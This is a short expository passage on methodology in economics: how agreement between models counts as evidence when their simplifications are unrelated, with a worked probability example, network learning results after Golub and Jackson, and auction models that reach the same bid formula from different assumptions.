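Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their simplifications are unrelated. Suppose a modeller thinks that a conclusion is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that every model will produce the conclusion if it is true, and that each has a 30% chance of producing it because of a simplification if it is false. One model that produces the conclusion raises its probability from 50% to 77%, and three models with unrelated simplifications raise it to 97%. But if all three share the simplification that could produce the false conclusion, the second and third models leave the probability at 77%.

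Golub and Jackson's result that large groups can find the truth holds for many networks and many sets of weights. All these cases assume that people take averages, so they don't show what happens when people do something else. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues changed that assumption and found that the result could fail for rules very close to averaging. The danger that small, persistent errors accumulate has broader support, because it appears with averages, with medians, and among Bayesians who misjudge other people's tastes.

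Models can also look more independent than they are. In the auction models, bidders subtract a constant either because they can't use other rules or because they can learn nothing about their rank from their value. These assumptions about people are quite different, but they lead to the same bid formula. If an economist derives a result about revenue from each, the second derivation shows that the result does not require bidders of limited ability, but it gives no further reason to believe that real bidders subtract a constant.
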